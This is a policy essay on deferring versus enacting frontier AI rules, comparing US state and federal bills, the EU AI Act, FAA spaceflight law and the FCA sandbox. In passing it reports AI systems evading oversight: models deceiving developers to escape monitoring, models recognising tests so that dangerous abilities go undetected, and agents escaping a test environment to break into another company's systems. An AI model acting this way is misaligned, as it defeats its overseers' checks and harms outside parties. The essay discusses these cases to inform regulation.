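EU lawmakers chose not to wait for conclusive evidence. The AI Act defines the systemic risks of general-purpose models to include "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, and its preamble mentions models that could make biological weapons easier to obtain or could copy themselves. According to the *Pitfalls* paper, as of February 2025 the EU had adopted nine of the 15 measures in full and five in part, while the United States had adopted one, a government AI safety institute.

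### Laws are slower than models

The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and needed an update before the next edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not capture the pace of change. In the 2026 edition, they noted that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have since gone well beyond that.

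The AI Act passed in March 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, 29 months later. Lawmakers who wait for conclusive evidence before starting to legislate add a similar delay to the years they spent waiting.

But slow lawmaking is also a reason not to write detailed rules early, because a statute drafted around today's models will also apply to future models nobody has seen. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. Those who want rules now usually answer that Congress should let an agency set standards and revise them, as the September letter proposes. That would probably work better than putting the details in a statute. Thierer fears this approach because an agency could tighten its rules without another vote in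 Congress.

### A temporary ban can acquire a lobby

When a ban on rules is about to end, the companies it protects know what they stand to lose, but the people whom rules would protect are scattered, and most don't know about the deadline. Congress will therefore hear mainly from companies that want an extension. Opponents of waiting point to the spaceflight bar, which Congress has extended several times, and to social media. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote that letting Silicon Valley "write its own rulebook" had left families vulnerable, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

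Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat who helped organize that letter, counted four attempts in just over a year by Congress or President Trump to override state AI laws. Opponents have had to organize again each time. When supporters tried to put a ban in the defense bill in November 2025, more than 250 organizations signed a letter against it, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025).

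This history shows that the industry's allies are persistent, but they persisted without any ban in place, and they lost the one direct Senate vote heavily. Supporters of a pause point out that rules attract defenders too. The premise is plausible but untested for AI, because Congress has never passed a ban that could come up for renewal.

### Which rules they want first

People who reject deferral disagree about what should come first:

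- Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories want the government, not companies, to set mandatory safety standards. They also want compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states may exceed.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want federal testing. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), their bill, would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. They told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
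- Obernolte and Trahan want companies to publish safety frameworks and submit to licensed outside verifiers. Their FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.
- Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care together with a federal power to block unsafe models.
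- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want a "kill switch" that a person can activate, which is a prescriptive rule much like the one in SB 1047.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to licensing. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) described it as requiring developers to give the Energy Department information on their models for "testing and approval". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, welcomed the bill as "an exciting step" in a post on its policy blog, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Federal testing may also get more attention in the next Congress. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, made it part of her own framework in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety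 framework* (2026). She is likely to chair the committee when Democrats take control.

Few of these proposals put security standards first, although a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have made developers explain publicly how they protect unreleased weights, but would not have set a minimum level of protection. The EU does require providers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately against theft and attack.

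This camp disagrees most sharply about preemption. The June draft would have fined violators up to $1 million a day and required audits twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois, but safety groups opposed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a "federal ceiling", as Roll Call reported. The 203 state legislators worried that it would void state laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material. These are sound criticisms of the draft's breadth. On frontier safety alone, though, its twice-yearly audits would have made it stricter than any state law, and its bar on state laws on AI development would have lasted only three years.

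### Would early rules entrench the largest firms?

A large company can bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily than a small one, and it can help write the standards. Once it has built its products around a rule, it has a reason to defend the rule even if the rule is wrong.

This charge is weaker for frontier models, because training costs already keep almost everyone out. Bengio and colleagues cite a projection that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. An audit costs little by comparison. The June draft applied its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the later bill limits continuing outside assessments to even larger ones. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that audits could expose trade secrets. Confidentiality rules for auditors would deal with much of that risk.

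Licensing is more vulnerable to the charge of protecting established companies. A regulator that must approve each model can keep a competitor out of the market for years, and those companies have an incentive to lobby for conditions that newcomers can't meet. Supporters have to argue that the danger is grave enough to justify this risk and that the regulator's tests work. The second claim is currently hard to support. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Official approval based on such a test might make people less careful.

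A binding rule can have a sunset date too, which partly addresses the worry about early mistakes. The June draft would have ended the authority of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would license the auditors, three years after enactment. Congress would then have had to decide whether to keep the audits. But a good rule would also lapse if Congress did nothing, and, as Solender notes, the two parties haven't regularly passed major legislation together for decades.

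## The case for mandatory reporting first and detailed rules later

Some people want binding law now, even though they doubt that anyone can yet write good design rules for frontier AI. They would let developers decide how to build their models but require them to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Most would also protect employees who raise alarms, and many would require outside audits. These requirements would ensure that the waiting period produced evidence, which the House's ten-year ban did not.

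California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws of this kind, and none of them prevents further regulation. Most of the federal versions would impose the same duties in exchange for a ban on some state laws, and most of the dispute has been over that exchange.

### Preparing to regulate

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

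- AI may bring a change at least as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to handle them.
- A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build institutions that can provide it.

An agency that starts hiring experts and setting up secure channels only once the danger is obvious will start too late. It will probably also regulate badly, so AI companies have their own reason to want a competent regulator. Winter and Bullock are just as wary of detailed rules written early. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

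They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. A reader who doubts the first assumption can support mandatory reporting without supporting a commitment that large, because reporting costs little. The Biden administration proposed a rule under which, by their estimate, about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department one email every few months. That leaves out the cost of the safety tests the emails would describe, but the largest developers already run such tests. Companies asked for changes to the rule but did not object to the basic idea. The proposal went no further after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

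In Winter and Bullock's version of a learning period, a legislature holds off on making rules by choice and can change its mind at any time, so nobody has to lobby for or against an extension. They do not ask Congress to bar anyone from making rules.

### Who should receive the information

A published safety plan lets academics, journalists and rival companies look for mistakes. A confidential report to an agency can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Winter and Bullock want both, and they would send the confidential reports to the federal government because most states lack the staff and security to handle them.

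Either kind of document contains only what the company chose to put in it, so employees need to be able to point out what is missing. California law already protects workers who report lawbreaking, and SB 53 adds protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" those risks. An engineer on another team who reported a danger would be protected from retaliation only if it also involved lawbreaking, and few laws cover AI. Winter and Bullock think that releasing, without warning, a model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos would probably have been legal.

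A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would close this gap by protecting anyone who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, but Congress has not passed it.

### The California, New York and Illinois laws

Anyone who trains a model above the three states' computing threshold must publish a report with each new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework covers how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident), how they protect the model's weights, and how they decide whether to use the model internally.

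The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and checks, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and summaries from the accounting firm KPMG show.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
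| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing of ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

New York's act was originally quite different from California's, but Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on an amendment that brought it into line, as IAPP's *The new frontier* describes. It still differs in applying only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this limit could help the act survive a claim that New York is unconstitutionally regulating commerce in other states.

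All three laws have an important weakness if their purpose is learning. An event generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it harms someone. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report it. Near misses are more common than disasters and let regulators learn with much less harm, so a law meant to gather experience should require developers to report them.

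### Trading reports for preemption

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, paired mandatory safety frameworks with a "three-year learning period" in a model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier research in three years would have had to publish a framework that included criteria for stopping training or release. During the learning period, states could not have imposed new duties on developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health.

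Unlike the House ban, Ball's bill imposed duties during the waiting period. Its weakness was incident reporting. Each framework had to include the developer's own commitments on reporting incidents to outsiders, but the bill set no deadline and named no agency to collect the reports.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, called the Great American AI Act, went much further. It paired a three-year bar on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits and incident reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It counted incidents that caused no actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than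 good as written. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The sponsors replaced the draft in July with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations publishes a report with each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
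- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years, also publishes a safety framework, hires an outside auditor every year and registers with the Commerce Department.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period also retains a licensed verifier, who judges on a continuing basis whether its precautions are good enough.

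According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a vague performance-based rule. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", which fits the duties on smaller developers better than those on the largest.

The bill improves on the state laws as a way to gather experience. Even if nobody got hurt, it would count as an incident a stolen model, a loss of control, or deception that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. But the sponsors' summary lists no whistleblower protections, while the June draft had at least weak ones.

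Another flaw in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that it lets a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the official could not extend the law to dangerous models that were cheap to train. Winter and Bullock want a regulator, not a statute, to define a frontier model, because a number in a statute quickly goes out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

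The bill limits the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power to suspend a model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. This would make it harder to repeat the events of June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

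LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. If H.R. 9925 does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

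Senator Maria Cantwell's October 7 framework sets out six principles for future laws, including mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Cantwell would therefore require more than reporting from the beginning. The bipartisan Senate talks have also moved beyond reporting, to a duty of care. In September the talks looked like the most likely route to a law in 2026, but *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. They have not produced a law.

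### Does disclosure change anything?

The law firm Akerman uses the term "buyer beware" for an approach in which companies publish their plans and the public judges them. A customer can avoid a company with a bad plan, but the people at risk from an AI-assisted epidemic are mostly not customers. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes mandatory standards and audits, along with a fair procedure for pausing a dangerous model.

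The best evidence for this objection is the framework that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published under SB 53. Bullock calls it barebones, says it describes the company's precautions in cursory, general terms, and sees no realistic way for California to demand more. The state laws require large developers to follow their own plans, which makes published promises enforceable but also gives developers a reason to promise little.

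One of supporters' two main answers is to let an agency set a minimum standard for the plans. New York's new office may be able to do this, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. The FRONTIER Act would require federal minimum standards within 180 days.

The other answer is auditing, which only Illinois requires. There the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thinks that eventually only the remote prospect of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring an auditor that approves whatever they do. The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers for the largest developers, require proof of their independence from the AI industry, and revoke the license of any verifier that approved inadequate precautions.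 It would also make verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. So the bill removes the weak check that Bullock describes and depends heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licenses.

Even a plan with little detail has some value, because officials can compare it with other companies' plans and with what later goes wrong. But a state that collects these documents without hiring people who understand them will learn very little, which is why Winter and Bullock care as much about staff as about disclosure.

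### Reports that turn into rules

People who favor a learning period suspect that reporting duties are the first step toward detailed regulation. The record partly supports them. Illinois added compulsory audits nine months after California passed a law without them. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set to which each state contributed a piece. Bullock, who supports these laws, writes that they were always meant to be a foundation for future efforts. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would turn a duty to have a plan into a duty to have one that the government finds adequate.

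There is also evidence on the other side. New York amended its act to match a milder law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest proposals failed to gain support, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute because they would soon be outdated. Opponents of regulation will find this less reassuring, because it leaves the standards to an agency.

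The prediction that reporting will lead to rules is probably right, at least for some companies. This is an objection only if the later rules would be bad, since a learning period is supposed to end in rules based on experience.

A stronger worry is that officials will write the rules before they have read many reports. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would fall before the first federal safety frameworks were due, a year after enactment. Officials could still draw on plans that companies had published under state law, but a bill designed around learning would probably require the frameworks before the rules.

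### What the states would give up

Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, objected to the June draft, saying "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call. In a document released with the draft, Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the federal version.

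But the draft reached well beyond those three laws. It covered any state law "specifically regulating" how companies develop a model, and Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect, not its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, a state law on how chatbots treat children might be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train the model. A Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly have been preempted. Bullock thought that replacing the state frontier laws one for one with stronger federal duties would be a reasonable compromise, but that the draft did not do this.

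The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to a one-for-one exchange. It displaces state duties only on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and only where they concern catastrophic risk. It leaves in place general laws, rules on how people use AI, and protections for minors. Even with this narrower wording, it has two drawbacks.

The bill would permanently take some powers from the states, whereas the June draft would have taken more but returned them after three years. Bullock's broader worry about preemption therefore applies with more force here. States pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, so a framework written in 2026 might stay in place long after it had become inadequate for more capable models. The agency could partly address this by updating its minimum requirements, but it could not add a new kind of duty.

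The bar on state laws would also take effect on enactment, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. California's duty to publish a plan could therefore end months before the federal one began. Courts might spare the existing laws, since the clause forbids only "new substantive obligations", but the sponsors' summary names all three state laws as its targets. Congress could prevent this gap by adding one sentence that kept state laws in force until the federal duties started.

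The Institute for Law & AI made a more general objection to the 2025 ban. It argues that deciding now which government should regulate a new technology is like furnishing an office building before drawing the blueprints. This should especially trouble supporters of a learning period, because if lawmakers know too little about AI to write safety rules, they may also know too little to decide permanently who should write them. Supporters can answer that some temporary arrangement is unavoidable and that fifty different ones would cost more, which is a fair defense of a three-year clause but a poor defense of a permanent one.

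### Making the pause depend on the reports

Ball's bill and the June draft each combined a pause on state rules with a reporting duty, but neither made the pause depend on reporting. If a developer had refused to publish its framework, the government could have penalized it, but states would still have been barred from regulating it. A conditional deferral would protect a developer from new rules only while it met its reporting duties. If it hid an incident, it would lose that protection and states could regulate it again.

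This would give companies a much stronger reason to report than a $1 million fine, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The $1 million daily fines in the 2026 federal drafts would add up faster, but only after an official discovered the violation and chose to pursue it.

It would be safer to make the pause depend on whether a company reports fully and on time than on what its reports contain. If bad news in a report ended the pause, companies would have a reason to avoid finding any. Critics see the same problem in waiting for proof of danger.

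Winter and Bullock also suggest if-then rules, which Congress would write in advance and which would take effect only if a stated event occurred, such as a model passing a set threshold for help with biological weapons. Because these rules would depend on what the reports contain, somebody other than the developer would have to run the test. Lawmakers would also have to agree beforehand on what would change their minds, which neither side in this debate has done very often.

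## Who bears the risk while the rules wait

When lawmakers postpone a safety rule, some people go without the protection it would have given. In US commercial spaceflight, they are the crew and paying passengers, who sign a form acknowledging the risk. In the UK's financial sandbox, they are a limited number of customers, and the regulator requires each firm to protect them in other ways during its test. Frontier AI fits neither arrangement well, because its most serious dangers reach people who may never have used it.

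### What the spaceflight law holds back

The U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* sets the learning period for commercial human spaceflight. It lets the Secretary of Transportation, acting through the FAA, regulate the design or operation of a launch vehicle to protect crew, government astronauts and passengers. Until January 1, 2028, though, these rules may cover only features and practices that have already led to a serious injury or a dangerous close call on a licensed or permitted commercial flight with people on board. The FAA must describe the incident when it issues the rule.

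The FAA can act after a close call without waiting for a death, but it can't act on analysis alone. If its engineers concluded from a company's drawings that a hatch would jam in a fire, the agency could not ban the hatch until the flaw had hurt or endangered someone on a commercial flight. A failure in a ground test would not count. Even when an event meets the conditions, the FAA doesn't have to make a rule. It made none after the 2014 crash that killed a pilot, the only event that had met the conditions by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025).

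The FAA may propose broader rules from 2028, but it estimated in 2023 that it would need about five years to get from its first formal consultation with the industry to a final rule. Passengers would probably keep flying without the new rules for some time after the learning period ends.

Several FAA rules that protect the public also help the people on board. The agency treats the crew as part of the system that keeps a vehicle away from populated areas, so it can regulate their training and surroundings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006), a pilot must hold an FAA certificate, the cabin air must sustain life and consciousness, and the operator or crew must be able to put out a fire before it disables the flight crew. The operator must also complete a flight test before carrying passengers. Passengers breathe the same cabin air as the crew, but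 the rules require a backup oxygen supply only for the crew.

The FAA has no authority between launch and reentry, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the safety of a tourist in orbit is up to the company. The end of the learning period won't give the FAA that authority.

### The public was never part of the experiment

In 1984, twenty years before the learning period began, Congress made the Department of Transportation responsible for protecting the public from commercial launches. Congress has never suspended that responsibility, and a clause in the learning-period provision preserves it. A company needs a license to launch, and the FAA can't waive that requirement for a flight with anyone on board.

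To launch, an operator has to keep the risk to the public within limits in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Requirements*. Three of them are:

- The expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed 0.0001 per launch.
- The chance of a casualty must not exceed one in a million for any individual member of the public.
- The chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft must not exceed one in a million.

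The expected number of casualties is an average. If companies flew 10,000 launches exactly at the limit, about one member of the public would die or suffer a serious injury.

Average casualties can be low even when a rare failure would be disastrous, so the FAA has a separate rule for failures that could hurt many people at once. For each phase of a flight, the operator must either use a system that ends the flight if the rocket goes wrong, satisfy the FAA that the vehicle has proved reliable enough, or show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average. The operator has to calculate the casualty figure as if the failure had already happened, so it can't pass by arguing that the failure is unlikely.

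An operator that breaks the rules can lose its license or pay up to $100,000 per violation for each day the violation continues. In 2024 the FAA proposed penalties of $633,009 against SpaceX over two launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

The FAA has recently loosened some of its protections for outsiders as launches have become more frequent. In October 2026 it dropped a rolling limit that had reduced the danger to aircraft from falling debris (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*). In November it proposed changes to its requirements on flight aborts and reentry risks, ahead of a wider overhaul of licensing in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*). The proposals would change how operators show they have guarded against accidents with multiple casualties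 (Jspace News, 2026, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*). The FAA could tighten these rules again without asking Congress, but it needs Congress's permission to write most rules for passengers.

### Consent, waivers and insurance

Spaceflight passengers get information in place of most safety rules. Before taking a passenger's money, the operator must list in writing every known hazard that could cause death or serious injury, and must say that there are also unknown hazards. It must disclose that the government has not certified the vehicle, and give the safety record of both human spaceflight in general and its own vehicle in language that a person without special training can follow. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions aloud before they sign a consent form that names the vehicle.

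The FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, a draft guide for operators, adds that people under 18 cannot give this consent and that an operator may not hand the job of informing passengers to another company. Before launch, the FAA checks that the operator has met the consent requirements, according to the agency's *Human Space Flight* page.

This consent is much more serious than clicking "I agree", but the safety record that the passenger reads may not mean much. A vehicle that failed on one flight in a hundred would still have about an 82% chance of a perfect record after its first 20 flights.

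NASA astronauts on commercial vehicles don't sign these forms. NASA's own standard requires companies to show, by analyzing the design, that the chance of losing the crew is no greater than 1 in 270. NASA can insist on this because it is a very large customer, while a tourist who thinks the risk is too high can only decline to fly.

Passengers also give up most of their right to sue. Under the U.S. Code's insurance and liability rules, the operator and the passenger each agree to bear their own losses from a licensed flight, and a similar waiver covers claims against the government. The requirement that passengers sign a waiver with the operator will lapse on September 30, 2028, unless Congress renews it.

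Congress held back rules to protect spaceflight passengers and also limited their ability to sue, so spaceflight is an awkward precedent for people who say that lawsuits will protect the public while AI rules wait. Thierer's AI proposal is better in this respect because it would leave ordinary liability in place.

Third parties, meaning people with no part in the flight, sign no waiver and can sue. The operator must carry insurance, or show that it has the money, to cover the "maximum probable loss", which is the largest loss the FAA reasonably expects from the launch. The law caps this requirement at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for damage to government property, or at the most coverage available on the world insurance market at a reasonable cost, if that is less. The policy also covers passengers against third-party claims, but not for their own injuries.

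For larger losses, the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* lets the government pay up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, adjusted for inflation. Congress must provide the money, and the government won't pay for damage from the operator's willful misconduct. This helps victims but is also a subsidy, since taxpayers would bear part of the cost of a very bad accident.

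The government has its own reason to care because two space treaties make a country liable for damage its launches cause in other countries. Congress created the insurance requirement in 1988 partly because of those treaties. No comparable treaty covers damage caused by AI models.

### What the UK sandbox relaxes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a regulatory sandbox in which it relaxes its rules for one firm at a time. An applicant must show that its product is within the sandbox's scope, is genuinely new and would benefit consumers. The firm must also be ready to test the product and need the FCA's help to do so. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) records that it accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds.

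Acceptance does not free a firm from the law. The current guide for applicants, the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, describes the scheme as "not regulatory exempt". A firm that needs authorization to offer a service must still get it, although the sandbox version is restricted, so it covers only the test that the firm and the regulator have agreed. The FCA can also:

- explain how it would apply its rules to the test
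- waive or change one of its own rules if the rule is too difficult for the purposes of the test
- promise in a letter not to take disciplinary action over the test while it runs

None of this limits the firm's liability to its customers. The FCA also can't waive national or international law, so the UK's laws against money laundering, which mainly protect people outside the test, continue to apply.

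The firm pays for most of the customers' protection. Every firm needs an exit plan so that it can end the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. Tests usually involve few customers for a limited time. The FCA also adds safeguards to suit the product. It required many firms that sent money abroad by digital currency to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the house's value without interest, so the FCA made it hold extra capital in case it had to provide the loans. In most tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser checked the software's recommendations, and in one of these tests customers were told to wait for a second message before acting on them.

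The FCA was stricter where a failure would have cost more. Several firms wanted to underwrite insurance during their tests but could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, even on a small scale. Some instead worked with an established insurer that took on the risk.

Australia's sandbox goes further than the UK's in relaxing rules. Since 2020 it has let eligible firms test some financial services for up to 24 months without a license, provided that customers' total exposure stays below A$5 million and the firm has arranged a way to compensate them. Singapore's central bank can lower requirements such as minimum capital during a sandbox test, but it keeps its rules on customer confidentiality, money laundering and the handling of customers' money.

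These schemes work because the losses are mostly money. If 300 customers can each put up to £1,000 into a test, they can lose at most £300,000 in total, and the firm can set aside enough to repay them.

### Why frontier AI fits neither model

Most frontier safety rules are aimed at harms like epidemics and cyberattacks on power grids. People can't opt out of these risks the way a passenger can decline to fly, and no developer could get consent from everyone who might be harmed.

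Limiting the number of customers doesn't help much either, because the damage doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users. One malicious person with a capable enough model might cause an epidemic. A small test is safer than a general release mainly because it is less likely to include such a person, especially if the developer checks who the users are. A cap also does nothing about harm a model causes before it has any customers, as when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

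If a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an event that killed a million people, the expected number of deaths would be one, which is 10,000 times the FAA's limit on expected casualties for a rocket launch. A model release isn't really comparable to a single launch, since the model may serve millions of people for a year or more. But even if all 154 commercial launches by US companies in 2024 had been at the FAA's limit, the expected total would have been only about 0.015 casualties.

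Copying that limit into AI law would be a mistake, though. The FAA requires accurate data and a statistically valid analysis, which is possible because engineers can calculate where debris is likely to fall. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly that precisely. A developer that had to prove its model stayed below 0.0001 expected casualties could probably never release one, so the rule would amount to a ban. Supporters of waiting are right that Congress has no ready-made safety limit to adopt.

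The FAA once had a milder version of the same problem. For traditional rockets, which fly once, it could base its rules on the detailed standards of government launch sites. Reusable vehicles were newer and had few established safety practices. The agency wrote more flexible rules for them, about the process a company had to follow, rather than leaving the public unprotected until it knew more.

The detailed rules became obsolete and the flexible ones turned out to be too vague, so in 2020 the FAA replaced both with a single set of performance-based rules. The FAA announced that operators had until March 2026 to move to the new rules. This history partly supports critics of early rules, because the agency had to start again, but the public had some protection throughout.

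The proposed pauses on AI rules divide the risk very differently. Frazier's bill would pause state rules on developing AI but not on using it. State protection would therefore continue against harms such as biased hiring but be suspended for the catastrophes that would mostly hurt outsiders. Frazier can answer that Congress should handle nationwide dangers and that his bill leaves it free to do so. In spaceflight, however, Congress first gave an agency the job of protecting outsiders and later deferred the other rules.

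### Lawsuits and ordinary users

Supporters of a pause can reply that the spaceflight comparison makes AI look too dangerous. Most people who use AI put only themselves at risk, for instance when they follow bad advice or let an agent delete their files. Anyone else who is harmed can sue. The largest AI developers have billions of dollars in revenue, so they could pay far more than the $500 million that a rocket company has to insure. That liability may make some developers more careful than any regulation would.

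This is a good argument about everyday harms. After a catastrophe, though, even victims who could prove which model was involved might lose, because the developer could argue that the criminal who used it was the legal cause of the harm. Courts sometimes accept such arguments, particularly when the crime was hard to foresee. Even for rocket launches, where investigators can usually tell whose debris caused the damage, Congress didn't rely on lawsuits alone to protect people under the flight path.

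The number of harmless uses is also the wrong measure, because a company may have 100 million users who never harm anyone else and one who does. Most rocket launches don't hurt anybody, and the FAA still licenses them all because a few could.

Even AI users give much weaker consent than spaceflight passengers do. Few people read a chatbot's terms of service, and those terms rarely include a list of past accidents. Many users are children, who could not consent to a spaceflight under the FAA's draft guidance. AI also affects people who don't use it, such as a job applicant whom an employer rejects based on a program's recommendation.

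A learning period is therefore easiest to defend for rules that protect adults from risks they have understood and accepted. These might include some rules on chatbot accuracy, but they do not include a rule against helping people make biological weapons.

### An AI pause with the same safeguards

If Congress wanted to copy the protections in spaceflight and finance, a pause on AI rules would look roughly like this:

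| Existing safeguard | Equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Rules to protect the public stay in force | The pause covers only rules that protect consenting adult users |
| License before launch | An independent review of catastrophic risks before release and before extensive internal use |
| Power to act after an injury or close call | An agency can restrict a feature or practice that caused harm or nearly did, and developers must report near misses |
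| Written consent | A plain account of known failures and past incidents, with a statement that no government has certified the model |
| Insurance for third parties | Compulsory cover up to an amount that the regulator sets |
| Few customers and a time limit | Early access for a small group of vetted users |
| Refunds and extra capital | The developer sets money aside to repay users' losses during the test |
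| Exit plan | The developer can withdraw the model at any time |
| Final report | The developer reports the results before a wider release |

The written account and the final report would cost little, since large developers already run tests and publish some of the results. The power to act after a close call would also cost companies little in normal times. But an agency that could act only after an event would be too late to prevent the worst harms, so this power would have to be combined with the advance review. The spaceflight law works the same way, since the FAA checks the danger to the public before every licensed launch.

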